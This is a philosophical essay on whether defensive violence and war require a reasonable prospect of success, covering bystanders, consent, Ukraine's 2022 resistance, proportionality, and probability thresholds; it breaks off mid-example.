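Duress is a harder case. Husak imagines an attacker who kills an innocent victim because someone will otherwise kill a hostage from his town. Husak admits that the attacker's lack of culpability may change the argument, but doesn't say exactly how. This attacker does choose to sacrifice the victim, so she could still have something to protest against, and perhaps she may scratch him. It's much less plausible that she may kill him when doing so wouldn't save her.

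### When the shot will also kill a bystander

Harming bystanders is even harder to justify, because they aren't threatening anyone. Suppose Wayne's last bullet will kill a gunman, then go through a wall and kill a cook asleep next door. Even if the shot were certain to save Wayne, saving one life wouldn't be enough to justify killing her. If he is going to die anyway, the case for shooting is weaker still.

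The gunman's guilt may mean that he deserves resistance and has a weaker claim to protection, but it doesn't weaken the cook's rights. Flanigan says that people must direct their protest at those responsible for the wrong. Flanigan could add that Wayne is protesting against the gunman and that the cook's death is only a side effect. But even if shooting is a fitting response to the gunman, that doesn't justify killing the cook. Husak would have to weigh her life against a value that may be infinitesimal. And since Steinhoff bases the necessity rule on precautions for innocent people, his leniency towards victims who have no hope of winning doesn't permit Wayne to kill her.

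Statman's solution lets a victim who can't be saved respond as forcefully as if her life could still be defended, but it can't be extended to harming bystanders. Suppose the gang has trapped five people instead of one. If the five could all save themselves by shooting, they might be justified in killing the cook as a side effect, since one innocent person would die rather than five. If defending their honour counted for as much as saving their lives, they could also kill her when they had no chance of surviving. Six innocent people would then die rather than five, which can't be the lesser evil. So whatever defending honour adds to the case for harming attackers, it can't justify harming bystanders in the way that saving lives might.

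Honour or protest might still justify small harms to people who aren't liable. Wayne could perhaps break a stranger's mirror to get a clear shot. But to justify killing or seriously injuring someone who isn't liable, a defender must point to a much greater evil that the act might prevent, so the chance of preventing it matters again. Øverland draws the same conclusion about war. Fighting normally kills innocent people and soldiers who are not very culpable, and he thinks only a likelihood of success can normally justify those deaths.

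## Why war is said to need better odds than self-defence

Wayne mainly risks his own life when he fires his last bullets, but a president who orders an army to resist an invasion risks the lives of soldiers and civilians, many of whom had no say in the decision. In *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, Uniacke (2014) defends the usual view that war requires a reasonable prospect of success and self-defence doesn't. She argues that the success condition rests on assumptions about political authority and responsibility that don't apply to a private defender. She also thinks many recent theorists wrongly treat the moral differences between war and self-defence as mere differences of degree.

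A financial comparison helps show why authority might matter. A woman may bet her own savings on a horse at 50 to 1, but if she manages a pension fund, she may not do the same with the pensioners' savings, because they gave her control of the money so that she would look after it. A government likewise holds its power to tax, conscript and command for the benefit of the people it governs. Braun's *Just War and Likelihood of Success* quotes a passage in which Guthrie and Quinlan appeal to this idea, describing a national leader as "responsible for the good of all the people".

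But political authority can't be the whole explanation. Suppose six strangers are hiding in Wayne's building, and the gang will probably search it and kill them if he shoots. Wayne has no political authority, yet he now needs a much better chance of success than when he was alone. Helen Frowe defends the success condition in war on these grounds. According to Neilsen, Frowe applies the same moral standards to wars as to individuals, and holds that even an individual may not expose bystanders to significant harm by using defence that will probably fail.

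Uniacke and Frowe both think that war requires a reasonable prospect of success, but Uniacke's explanation concerns the position of the person deciding, while Frowe's concerns the people who will get hurt. Frowe's explains the case of the six strangers better. Uniacke's has an advantage when the people in danger are the government's own soldiers, who aren't bystanders but fight on the orders of someone with authority over them.

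### Soldiers under orders and civilians in the way

Lang says that soldiers fight on orders from their superiors and that their lives are as precious as anyone else's. Their role exposes them to danger, but he thinks this doesn't entitle a government to waste their lives in futile fighting.

His other reason is that wars rarely kill only soldiers. When the defending army faces impossible odds, civilian casualties may be higher as well, especially if the aggressor ignores the rules of war. The fighting may also destroy infrastructure and cultural heritage that the community would need to recover. Bad odds can therefore count against a war twice, since they reduce the good that fighting is likely to do and may increase the harm.

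The argument about orders has less force when soldiers are volunteers. Someone who joins a professional army has agreed to obey orders and face serious danger, but it's doubtful that she has agreed to die in a battle her commanders know to be pointless. Conscripts and most civilians haven't agreed even to the ordinary dangers of war.

### Does the condition favour the bully?

Under the success condition, the stronger the aggressor, the worse the victim's odds, and so the harder it is to justify resistance. Lang considers the objection that this favours bullies. If a powerful man corners a weaker one to beat him up, we admire the weaker man for standing up to him. It seems perverse to tell a small state that it must give in because its enemy is so large. The condition also gives aggressors a reason to become so powerful that resisting them is wrong. Neilsen similarly worries that states might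 build up their arsenals, perhaps even with nuclear weapons, to put their own prospect of success beyond doubt.

Lang replies that war differs from a boxing match because a boxer takes the punches himself, whereas a government that resists an aggressor sends other people into danger. The success condition exists to protect those people, and it does not give the aggressor a right to be left alone.

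The reply is good because we already accept similar limits elsewhere. If a kidnapper will kill ten hostages when the police storm his building, the police may have to hold back for the hostages' sake. He gains from having so many hostages, but nobody concludes that he has a right to keep them.

Kidnappers still benefit when police hold back, and aggressors still benefit when small states surrender, so the incentive remains. A government should count this against surrendering if it has evidence that resistance would deter later attacks. The condition doesn't prevent other countries from helping, and if they send enough weapons, resistance that would have been wrong for the victim alone may become permissible.

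An aggressor might also promise not to hurt anyone if the victim state surrenders. Philosophers call this the problem of bloodless invasion, and it makes resistance look like the cause of all the deaths. Lang answers that you shouldn't trust the promises of someone who threatens to kill you unless you let him move into your house. He may also be harder to resist once he is inside.

Suppose the promise is credible anyway. Lang compares the invader to a mugger who will kill his victim unless she hands over £50. She may not kill him just to keep the money, but she may shove him away. If he then tries to kill her, she may kill him. Lang thinks she needn't wait for the attempt if she knows that he will respond this way. Similarly, a state may use some force to keep its independence, and lethal force once the invader escalates.

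This explains why the invader can't complain, but not what a government may ask of its own soldiers and civilians, which Lang treats as a further question. He says leaders shouldn't make decisions that will predictably lead to mass slaughter unless they suspect that their people face enslavement or mass killing anyway.

### Ukraine in 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its forces outnumbered and outgunned Ukraine's, and attacked an airport on the outskirts of Kyiv from the air. Neilsen reports that experts expected the capital to fall within the week. Braun adds that three American officials reportedly told *Newsweek* that it would fall within days and that Ukrainian resistance would end soon afterwards. Ukraine's ambassador to Germany, Andrij Melnyk, said that the German finance minister, Christian Lindner, had told him, "You have a few hours."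 By Melnyk's account, Lindner saw no sense in supplying weapons or in cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments.

Braun points out that if a war must meet every condition to be justified, this assessment would have made Ukraine's defence unjustifiable. Most people find that very hard to believe.

But Kyiv didn't fall. Ukraine drove back part of the invasion and launched a counteroffensive in 2023. By the war's third year, when Braun was writing, it had fought Russia to a stalemate in the east. Neilsen puts the losses in roughly the first year at 18,000 Ukrainian civilian casualties, up to 13,000 Ukrainian soldiers killed, and an estimated 200,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded. In December 2025, The Tyee's *War And Power Oddly Cheering* (2025) described the war as ongoing, with the United States no longer giving Ukraine direct aid but selling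 weapons to NATO countries that passed them on.

The war has made the success condition unpopular. In *Making Sense of “Likelihood of Success” in the Just War Tradition*, Joustra introduces a set of essays from 2024 and divides their writers into "reformers and rejecters". He found nobody who defended the condition in isolation from the rest of just war theory, though he grants that the sample may be too small to prove much. In 2025 Joustra and Patterson edited a book, *Just War Theory and Likelihood of Success*, in which several chapters share titles with those essays. It argues that theorists who keep the condition must reconsider it as part of just war theory as a whole. Otherwise, it could favour the powerful and rule out almost any rebellion or resistance.

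Braun, one of the reformers, distinguishes wars of necessity, where only force can protect vital interests, from wars of choice, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He thinks poor odds should count heavily against wars of choice but are secondary in wars of necessity. He follows the historian James Turner Johnson, who held that poor odds make a war less justifiable without removing all justification for it. Morkevičius, a political scientist, would rather abandon the condition. Neilsen says that it needs a broader definition of success to survive, and that perhaps it should be dropped altogether. Public Discourse keeps the condition as a matter for the leader's judgement and holds that Ukraine satisfied it.

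These writers draw on three facts about Ukraine, each of which supports a different conclusion about the success condition. The forecasts were wrong, Ukraine's leaders could restate their aim, and its people were willing to fight.

### The forecast was wrong

Morkevičius argues that estimating whether a war will achieve its aims is "fiendishly difficult", and that a scientific-sounding condition may distort what is really a matter of judgement. Neilsen notes that forecasters tend to count tanks and money and neglect morale, leadership and help that arrives later.

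A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. If forecasters give each of twenty small states a 5% chance of holding out, they should expect about one to do so. Ukraine's survival therefore doesn't prove by itself that the forecasters misread the evidence. The military historian Phillips O'Brien thinks they did misread it. The Tyee quotes his view that Putin's army was "arguably the most overrated military force of the modern world". If he is right, governments need better estimates, but that wouldn't justify ignoring the odds.

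Neilsen herself accepts that the odds matter in a battle. Her example is the Nek, at Gallipoli in the First World War, where commanders sent wave after wave of Australian troops into gunfire. She suggests that the success condition might belong among the rules for conducting a war. A battle is usually easier to forecast than a whole war, but if it's wrong to order soldiers into a hopeless assault, it's hard to see why ordering them into a hopeless war made up of such assaults would be acceptable.

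Ukraine also shows that forecasts can affect the odds. Lindner's prediction was a reason not to send Ukraine weapons, and without foreign weapons it would have been more likely to lose. Zelensky's decision to stay and fight helped persuade other governments that their help would not be wasted. Germany later became Ukraine's main European supplier. An estimate of what fighting can achieve should therefore include the chance that fighting will attract allies.

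Whether the prospect of success is reasonable depends on the defender's own evidence, and Ukraine's government probably knew more than foreign analysts did about whether its troops would stand their ground. Public Discourse emphasises that Zelensky and his commanders judged that they could blunt the attack. But a leader's confidence isn't enough without good evidence for it. Putin was confident too, and nobody thinks that his expectations gave his invasion a reasonable prospect of success.

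### The aim could be restated

Public Discourse describes Ukraine's minimal aim as keeping a government independent of Moscow, and its maximal aim as regaining all territory within its pre-2014 borders. In February 2022, Ukraine's government might have had a fair chance of achieving the minimal aim even if it had little hope of achieving the maximal one.

On the gloomiest forecasts, however, even the minimal aim had very little chance of success, so adopting it wouldn't have satisfied the condition. Lindner and the American officials predicted that Ukraine's capital would fall within days, not that the country would survive with less territory, and Lindner expected that Germany might soon be dealing with a puppet government.

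As the war went better than expected, Ukraine's aims became more ambitious. Zelensky at first said that pushing Russian forces back to the line of 24 February without unnecessary losses would be a victory, and he reportedly showed some flexibility about Crimea. By December 2022 he was insisting on the return of all Ukrainian territory. Neilsen cites a Gallup poll in which 91% of Ukrainians also defined winning this way, while experts still considered such a victory highly unlikely. Ukraine's survival was therefore little evidence that it had a reasonable prospect of regaining Crimea.

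Guthrie and Quinlan conclude from a leader's duty to the common good that leaders must consider the odds. The common good includes the lives of the people who will die in the war. Braun might answer that a war for national survival is justified even when the odds are poor, because surrender would betray the same duty. But when a country's survival is at stake, a small increase in the chance of success is more valuable without being larger.

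The consequences of surrender also matter. Neilsen points to evidence that Russian forces killed at least 441 civilians near Kyiv outside any legal process and forcibly took children from their families. If a government has good reason to expect such treatment, surrendering may save far fewer lives than it seems to.

### The population was willing to fight

Neilsen's most important argument is about consent. Frowe compares civilians to bystanders endangered by a hopeless defender. Neilsen objects that an invaded country's civilians aren't mere bystanders, because the army is fighting on their behalf and they stand to lose if it doesn't fight. Many Ukrainians volunteered. If a population understands that it will probably lose and still wants to resist, she suggests, that decision is its own to make.

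Willingness to fight improves the odds, because an army with high morale is harder to defeat. It would matter even if it had no effect on the odds, because people have less to complain about when they have agreed to a risk. Lang accepts something like this when he says that what a government may do could depend on popular support, as long as citizens have adequate information about their chances.

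It's harder to say how much agreement there was in Ukraine. Volunteers had clearly agreed to fight, but they couldn't agree on behalf of conscripts. Gallup asked people what would count as winning, not whether they would accept a given risk of death to achieve it. Even if 91% had accepted such a risk, that would leave out 9% of adults and all children.

### Deciding for other people

These cases suggest that the more of the risk a decision imposes on others who have not agreed to it, the better its chance of success has to be. Wayne needs little or no hope of success when he is alone, but considerably more when six strangers share his building. A government usually needs more still.

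Suppose a commander has a 10% chance of holding a bridge long enough to save a nearby town, and 100 soldiers will probably die in the attempt. If all 100 volunteered after hearing the odds, the order may well be permissible. If they are conscripts who will go to prison if they refuse, the order is harder to justify, even though the likely gains and losses are the same. And if the fighting will also kill 300 villagers who can't leave, a 10% chance may be far too low.

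The difference between the volunteers and the conscripts suggests that consent matters as well as the amount of harm. A proportionality test could account for consent by giving less weight to harms that people have agreed to risk. However, Uniacke argues in later work that rules meant to guide action shouldn't merge morally distinct elements. That is a reason to ask separately who agreed to the danger, since a government that only adds up expected deaths could easily overlook consent.

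If the principle is correct, Uniacke is right that governments usually need better odds than private defenders, but the difference may only be one of degree. Political authority matters largely because it lets a few people impose enormous risks on millions of others. Uniacke could reply that officials also owe their citizens a special duty of care, as a pension fund manager owes one to pensioners. But that duty wouldn't prevent the manager from making a risky investment if every pensioner understood the odds and asked her to.

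A unanimous population is therefore a good test. Suppose all 10,000 adults on an island learn that they have a 2% chance of defeating an invader and that most of them will die if they fight. In a secret ballot, they all vote to resist. They are choosing under a terrible threat, but so is a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery because she has cancer, and doctors rightly accept her consent. The adults are then in much the same position as Wayne, and it would be strange for their government to forbid them to fight because the odds are too low.

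Their agreement has limits, though. Someone who voted to fight in the first week may want to stop after seeing what war involves, so the government can't treat one vote as permission to keep fighting indefinitely. The island's children haven't agreed to anything, and their parents' authority over them surely doesn't extend to every hopeless battle. Some of the invading soldiers may be frightened conscripts who bear little blame for the war.

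People outside the island may be in danger as well. *Legitimate Authority in War* distinguishes the people on whose behalf a war is fought from those it will harm, two groups that only partly overlap. Suppose the islanders can defend themselves only by sinking a tanker, which will poison a neighbouring country's water supply. The neighbours didn't vote, and the islanders can't accept the risk for them. Even if the islanders are unanimous, they would need a much better than 2% chance of success to justify poisoning their neighbours' water.

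## How low a probability can justify serious harm

Islanders who could save themselves only by poisoning their neighbours' water would need much more than a 2% chance of success to justify doing so. How much more depends on how many neighbours the poison would harm and how much the islanders stand to lose. But judging proportionality already involves comparing those things, so it's unclear what a separate condition about the odds adds.

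### Does proportionality already cover the odds?

According to one argument, the success condition is redundant because proportionality already rules out hopeless wars. Proportionality compares a war's expected good with its expected harm. The expected good is the value of success multiplied by how much fighting raises the probability of success, so it shrinks as the odds get worse. A hopeless war therefore has too little expected good to justify its harm.

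Hurka accepts this argument in *Proportionality and Necessity*. Steinhoff (2014), in *Just Cause and ‘Right Intention’*, goes further. He treats last resort and prospects of success as "subcriteria of proportionality", and proportionality as part of just cause. One of his reasons is that a theorist who first asks whether a cause could in principle justify killing, and then whether it does so in the case at hand, weighs the same things twice, and only the second weighing settles whether the killing is justified. Steinhoff makes this point about just cause, but it applies equally well to a separate test of the prospects of success.

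The argument shows that hopeless wars usually fail both tests, but not that every war with poor odds does. Suppose an enemy battery is about to fire nerve gas at a city of a million people. A commander can shell the battery, but doing so has only a 1% chance of preventing the attack and will kill ten farm workers nearby. Nobody would call 1% a reasonable prospect of success. On average, though, the shelling would save 10,000 people and kill ten, and most of us would want the commander to try.

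Pruss admits that in some hypothetical cases a war would be proportionate even though it would probably fail. He thinks such a war is justified, so he would drop the success condition and keep a proportionality test that takes account of probability. Strictly speaking, the success condition isn't redundant, because it would rule out these wars, which Pruss thinks is a mistake.

Uniacke has a different objection to merging the conditions. Suppose children are suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car. A passer-by can smash the window with someone's valuable antique war club, or try a screwdriver, which is much less likely to break toughened glass. Choosing between the tools mainly requires predicting what will work, whereas deciding that the children matter more than the club requires a value judgement. Uniacke thinks Steinhoff confuses the two when he calls an unreliable means disproportionate.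 Steinhoff's *Reply to Critics* (2023) defends merging necessity with proportionality in war, though he treats them as separate conditions in self-defence.

A proportionality test can use a prediction of success even though, as Uniacke rightly says, predicting success and judging proportionality are different. For example, a surgeon's forecast that an operation has a 30% chance of working isn't a value judgement, but the patient needs it to decide whether the operation is worth the pain.

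*In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria* (Pattison 2023) offers a more practical defence of the traditional list. Pattison distinguishes the ideal morality of war, which largely ignores problems such as poor information and dishonest leaders, from the non-ideal morality that governments need. At the ideal level, he thinks every condition, even just cause, reduces to proportionality. But if South Africa's president were deciding whether to join an intervention to protect the Tigrayan people in Ethiopia, telling him that the war must be proportionate would be true but not much help. The traditional conditions point him to facts that indicate whether the war is likely to be proportionate. They also make abuse harder, because any leader can claim that a war is proportionate, and the conditions give critics something more specific to check.

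Pattison applies this argument to just cause, legitimate authority and last resort, and it also applies to the success condition. A government that reports only its expected good can conceal terrible odds when its aim is very valuable. If it has to state the odds separately, others can challenge them.

However, this makes the success condition a rule of thumb, and Pattison accepts that the traditional conditions have exceptions. He compares them to an imaginary "principle of large armies". If larger armies tended to fight more proportionate wars, an army's size would be useful evidence of proportionality, but a small army wouldn't make a war wrong. Poor odds are good evidence that a war is disproportionate when the stakes are ordinary, but much weaker evidence when a million lives are at stake. The rule of thumb is therefore least reliable where it would give a different answer from a careful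 proportionality test. To forbid the shelling, one would have to show that low odds matter in their own right.

### Choosing between means with different odds

Probability also affects which means a defender may use. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan begins with the traditional rule that a defensive act is unnecessary only if a less harmful alternative is at least as likely to work. As far as necessity is concerned, this rule always lets a defender choose the means most likely to work, however much extra harm it does.

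Suppose ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people, and a third party can stop them in one of two ways. She can kill all ten attackers, which has a 99% chance of saving all 100 victims. Or she can kill one attacker, which is certain to save them but will also kill two innocent bystanders. The traditional rule favours the second plan, since it is surer and kills three people instead of ten. McMahan thinks this is a mistake and that she should choose the first. The second plan's extra 1% chance of success saves one more victim on average, but the plan kills two innocent bystanders.

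McMahan concludes that necessity requires the best trade-off between the harm a defender prevents and the harm she causes. Prevention can vary in probability and in completeness. A defender might have a 99% chance of averting a whole injury, or be certain of averting 99% of it. Harm to a liable person counts for less, but liability doesn't settle every comparison. If a victim can save herself either by killing a would-be murderer or by giving a bystander a painful bruise, he thinks she should bruise the bystander.

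Some invented numbers show how the trade-off works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case of a victim who can either kill his attacker or break his arm. Count Victim's death as a loss of 100, Attacker's death as 100w and Attacker's broken arm as 5w. Here w is the fraction of its normal weight that harm to Attacker keeps, given that he is liable. Killing him gives Victim a 0.9 chance of survival, which leaves a 0.1 chance of losing 100. The expected loss is therefore 10 + 100w. If breaking his arm has only a 0.1 chance of saving Victim, the expected loss from doing that is 90 + 5w. Killing is better when

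10 + 100w < 90 + 5w, or w < 0.84

If breaking the arm has a 0.7 chance of working instead, killing is better when

10 + 100w < 30 + 5w, or w < 0.21

If w is 0.5, Victim may kill Attacker in the first case but not in the second. Killing has a 0.9 chance of success in both, so a rule based only on that chance would treat them the same. The cases differ in how much is gained by killing Attacker rather than breaking his arm. At the same w, breaking the arm becomes the better choice once its chance of working exceeds 0.425.

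McMahan offers a way to make these comparisons without numbers. The defender treats the less harmful option as the default and asks whether the extra harm of the other option would be proportionate to the extra protection. Suppose a victim can stop a murderer without harming him but will get a painful bruise. Killing him would spare her only the bruise, so it would be disproportionate. If sparing him would leave her with two broken legs, killing him might be proportionate. McMahan warns that this method may go wrong when there are three or more options. A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because some considerations may arise only when one compares A with C directly.

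The answers also depend heavily on w. Hurka reports that on standard military views it is not disproportionate to kill a hundred or even a thousand enemy soldiers if necessary to save one of one's own. That would make w no more than 0.001, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a soldier could justify killing one enemy. On this view, the odds hardly restrict harm to enemy soldiers, just as they seemed to matter little when Wayne shot at the gang. Hurka notes that many people give enemy deaths more weight in deciding whether to go to war, and that some would also give more weight to the deaths of conscripts. But in most wars, the odds matter chiefly because of harm to people who aren't liable to any.

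### The discount view

According to the discount view, a low chance of success matters only because it lowers the expected good that a defender weighs against the harm. When the harm falls on people who aren't liable, the view can be written as

pB ≥ kH

where p is the gain in probability, B is the good that success would achieve, and H is the harm. The multiplier k is greater than 1, because doing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it.

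Suppose k is 3 and the act will certainly kill one innocent person. If the act could save five people, p must be at least 0.6. If it could save a thousand, p need only be 0.003, and if it could save all eight billion people alive, p need only be about 4 in 10 billion.

The first of these results is believable. If a runaway trolley will certainly kill five people, Engineer may turn it towards Workman, because the expected number of people saved is 1 × 5, which is greater than 3. If there is instead a 50% chance that the trolley's brakes will stop it in time, turning it only raises the five's chance of survival from 50% to 100%. The expected number saved is then 2.5, which is less than 3, so Engineer should leave the trolley alone.

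Nobody knows the true value of k, and it probably varies with the kind of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a rescuer whose grenade will kill a bystander as a side effect, and assumes that throwing it is permissible to save five people but not four, which would put k between 4 and 5. Hurka says that moralities with strong rules against killing allow killing an innocent person only to save "a hundred or a thousand" others. He adds that just war theory is stricter about civilian deaths that soldiers intend than about those they merely foresee. Many just war theorists would forbid a state to intentionally kill 10,000 people by bombing foreign cities, even if that were the only way to save 100,000 of its own civilians. This suggests that k is more than 10 for intended killing. Hurka thinks just war theory counts civilian deaths that are side effects only somewhat more heavily than the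 lives saved.

The table gives the lowest gain in probability that would justify one certain death for different values of k.

| People the act might save | k = 3 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 60% | never | never |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 100% |
| 8 billion | about 4 in 10 billion | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 8 million |

The value of B needs care too, because each benefit a government includes in it lowers the chance of success needed to justify a war. Hurka argues that only some benefits count. Military spending might end a recession, but that can't help to justify a war, so a government can't use it to make up for a low chance of success. Economic benefits may count if they result from achieving the just cause. If Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil, preventing the damage to the world economy would have strengthened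 the case for fighting him. Hurka thinks there are far fewer restrictions on which harms count, so a recession caused by the war would count against it.

### Risking harm and harming for certain

So far the harm has been certain, but often it is only a risk. Steinhoff gives the example of Serbia's resistance to NATO's bombing campaign. By NATO's account, that resistance killed none of its personnel. He says it is easier to justify exposing people to a risk of death than killing them. The discount view can allow for this by multiplying the harm by its probability. If Engineer's action has only a one-in-ten chance of killing Workman, H falls from 1 to 0.1. With k at 3, a gain of 0.06 would then justify trying to save the five.

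Multiplying a harm by its probability may not be enough, however. Lazar, in *Risky Killing*, argues that riskier killings of innocent people are objectively worse than less risky ones. Suppose two soldiers fire at a gunman and each kills a different passer-by. The first thought she had a 1% chance of hitting a passer-by, and the second thought she had a 60% chance. Both victims suffer the same harm, but on Lazar's view the second soldier has wronged hers more seriously. She showed greater disrespect by caring so little about his life. She also revealed a disposition to harm him whenever the risk of killing an innocent person was 60% or lower, which leaves him less secure.

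If Lazar is right, k should perhaps rise with the probability of harm. Exposing 100 people to a 1% risk of death and killing one person for certain both cause one death on average, but on this view the certain killing would need a better chance of success to justify it. That seems plausible, and it would help explain why people accept road building, which predictably kills some workers, but would never accept a road that required the contractor to deliberately kill one.

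Defenders may also be unsure whether the person they would harm is liable. In *Subjective proportionality*, Tomlin (2019) points out that philosophers often assume that defenders know everything about the threat and their options, though no actual defender does. He argues that the natural remedy of simply comparing expected harm with expected good is flawed, and begins to develop a more sophisticated calculation. His 2025 book on proportionality also has a chapter on the subject.

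A murderer's death shouldn't count as much as his victim's, so simply counting lives is the wrong test of whether a defender may kill. Suppose the homeowner with a shotgun is 80% sure that the man at her door is the murderer and not his innocent twin. If he is the murderer, he will certainly kill her unless she shoots. Shooting kills one person for certain and saves 0.8 of a life on average, so if only the number of lives mattered, she would never be allowed to shoot unless she was completely sure he was the murderer.

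She could instead give each possibility its own weight. Let q be the chance that the man is the murderer. Her own death counts as 100, the murderer's as 20 because he is liable, and the twin's as 300 because he isn't. Shooting is then proportionate when

100q ≥ 20q + 300(1 − q)

which works out at about 79%. At 80% she may just about shoot, and at 70% she may not. These particular weights are debatable, but any sensible calculation has to consider who might be standing at the door as well as how many people might die.

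### Tiny chances of enormous goods

The discount view gets harder to believe as the good at stake gets bigger. Suppose a laboratory guard works out that shooting a blameless technician would reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by one in a billion, because she is slightly more careless with samples than her replacement would be. With eight billion people alive, shooting her would save eight lives in expectation. That is more than 3, so if k is 3, the shooting seems to be permissible on the discount view.

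Most people would find this monstrous. Raising k to 1,000 would protect the technician only while the reduction in risk stayed below one in eight million. If B also includes ten trillion future people and k is 3, the guard would need to reduce the risk by only 3 in 10 trillion. On this reasoning, a large enough good can make up for any chance of success, however small. Philosophers who write about decisions under risk call this fanaticism.

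A supporter of the discount view can reply that p is a *net* gain, so the guard must also count the ways that shooting the technician might make an outbreak more likely. She might drop a sample, for example, or the shooting might drive experienced staff out of the laboratory. When the claimed benefit is one in a billion, side effects like these could easily cancel it or make p negative.

An even better reply appeals to necessity. If the bystander with two trolleys may not kill the workman when she could instead save five other people without harming anyone, then the guard also has to consider other ways of doing as much good, such as buying the technician better gloves. Almost anyone who could kill someone to reduce the risk of a catastrophe by one in a billion could reduce it by at least as much without hurting anybody.

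These replies deal with most realistic examples, but they depend on the facts of each case. The objection still applies if we stipulate that shooting the technician would reduce the risk overall and that nothing else would reduce it.

Even then, it matters why the gain is so small. Suppose an asteroid will certainly destroy humanity unless an old missile deflects it. The missile has a one-in-a-billion chance of working, and launching it will kill a technician trapped in the silo. The gain is the same as in the guard's case, but launching the missile seems reasonable. The trapped technician will almost certainly die in the impact anyway, so the launch deprives her only of the time before the impact. By contrast, the technician in the laboratory would very probably have lived for decades.

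The discount view can explain this difference, because H should measure how much worse off the act makes its victim. A remedy that will probably fail against a nearly certain catastrophe may therefore be much easier to justify than one that is sure to work against a very unlikely catastrophe. Unfortunately for the discount view, the laboratory case is of the second kind, and the technician's loss there is a full death. (The sums change again if the act itself could cause extinction, because the possible harm is then as large as the good.)

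### The floor view

The floor view rejects the guard's reasoning more directly, holding that some chances of success are too low to justify serious harm, however great the good at stake. The chapter *Last Resort and Proportionality* comes close to this view. It lists a reasonable prospect of success separately from proportionality and treats both as necessary for the harms of war to count as a lesser evil. If a reasonable prospect of success is a separate necessary condition, no amount of good can compensate for its absence.

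One argument for a floor is that long-run averages do little to justify an act when its chance of success is tiny. If a thousand commanders each faced a different gas attack and shelled the battery with a 1% chance of success, about ten cities would survive, which gives each commander a good reason to care about the average. With k at 3, the discount view allows killing one person for a chance of about 4 in 10 billion of saving humanity. People would have to repeat that act about 2.7 billion times, killing a third of the human race, before they could expect it to work once. A supporter of the discount view will say that the calculation is still correct, since it would save three people for each one killed, but each victim could fairly complain that her death was almost certain to save no one.

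It is very difficult to say where the floor should be. Lang takes "reasonable" to mean a fighting chance, which suggests at least a few per cent. But a floor of 2% would forbid the commander to shell the gas battery, and a million people would probably die so that ten could live. To avoid results like that, the floor would have to be so low that nobody would call a chance just above it a reasonable prospect.

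Vagueness alone isn't a serious objection to the floor view. A supporter could say that one in a billion is clearly too low and one in ten clearly isn't, even without knowing exactly where the floor lies. McMahan draws a comparable line between people who innocently pose a threat. He holds the careful driver who loses control of her car liable to defensive harm, but not a man whose phone call will detonate a bomb that a terrorist has secretly wired to his phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that both ran a small risk of killing somebody, so the difference looks like one of degree. It seems odd that such a small difference should decide whether a person may be killed.

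The floor view has the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose the floor is 1%, k is 3 and all eight billion people are at risk. The inequality allows a defender to kill nearly 27 million innocent people if she has a 1.01% chance of saving everyone, but the floor forbids her to kill even one if the chance is 0.99%. A difference of 0.02 percentage points is too small to matter that much.

A sliding scale would avoid this jump. The multiplier k could rise as the chance of success falls, so that it is 3 when success is certain, 30 when the chance is 10% and 300 when it is 1%. This amounts to replacing k with 3/p, which turns the inequality into

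p²B ≥ 3H

To justify one certain death, a defender would then need a 77% chance of saving five people, about a 5.5% chance of saving a thousand, or about a 1 in 50,000 chance of saving everyone. The commander could still shell the gas battery, and the guard couldn't shoot the technician to reduce the risk by one in a billion. But this no longer sets a minimum probability, because a large enough good can compensate for any chance, however small. Including enough future people in B would make the guard's argument work again.

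Small chances can also add up. Suppose 200 gunners surround the gas battery. Each can fire one shell, which has an independent 0.5% chance of preventing the attack and will kill one bystander. If the floor is 1% and applies to each shot, nobody may fire. Yet if they all fire, they will kill 200 bystanders but have a 63% chance of saving a million people. It would be absurd for every gunner not to fire because his own shell probably won't work.

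The obvious solution is to apply the floor to the whole plan. That works well enough when the gunners have one commander, but the right answer is less clear if they belong to 200 different countries and can't communicate. The bystanders and the city are in the same position either way, so it's hard to see why the command structure should determine whether the shots are permissible.

Suppose, then, that each gunner may consider what all the gunners could achieve together. A million guards in a million laboratories could use the same reasoning. If each shot a technician and so reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they would reduce it by about 0.1%. That might well be above the floor, and it would save eight million people on average but kill a million. Applying the floor to whole plans therefore doesn't reliably protect the technicians. In practice, they are protected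 because their employers could make the laboratories safer without shooting anyone.

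## When the probability is a guess

The guards and gunners in these examples all know their exact odds. A real commander would not know that shelling a gas battery has a 1% chance of working. At best, a staff officer would have given her that estimate, and he might have chosen 1% only because he thought the chance was small.

The word "reasonable" is ambiguous. It can describe the size of the chance, which is how Lang reads it. It can also describe the defender's belief, in which case she needs good grounds for her estimate of the chance. An estimate can be high without good grounds, as when a general is sure of victory because he dreamt about it, or very low with excellent grounds, as when a surgeon's records show that an operation works one time in 200.

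Writers on war often fail to distinguish the two readings. Paul Ramsey, a pioneer of modern just war theory, wrote that leaders can have "a reasonable expectation of success, but only reasonable expectation, not assurance". Frances Harbour, whose analysis Buzar summarises, notes that Ramsey and others use "hope", "chance", "prospect" and "probability" interchangeably, though the words suggest different degrees of uncertainty. She prefers "reasonable probability" because there is nearly always some hope or chance of success, while a probability requires a judgement based on evidence, and "reasonable" makes the standard stricter. For example, an unexpected storm changed the Spanish Armada's odds in 1588, but the British would have been mistaken to rely on another against a German invasion in 1940.

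Harbour is right about the storm, but the word "probability" helps only with the second reading. One in a billion is also a probability, and someone could have excellent evidence for it, so requiring good evidence doesn't determine how high the chance must be.

### A known 5% and a guessed 5%

A drone full of explosives is flying towards a hall, where it will kill 100 people unless someone stops it. A security officer can jam its controls, but this will also bring down a light aircraft and kill the pilot, who has nothing to do with the attack. If k is 3, the officer needs at least a 3% chance of saving the people in the hall, since that would save three people on average for the one she kills.

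She puts the chance that her jammer will stop the drone at 5%. In one version, engineers have tested the jammer 1,000 times against the same kind of drone, and it has worked 50 times. In the other, she took it out of its box this morning and said 5% when her boss demanded a number.

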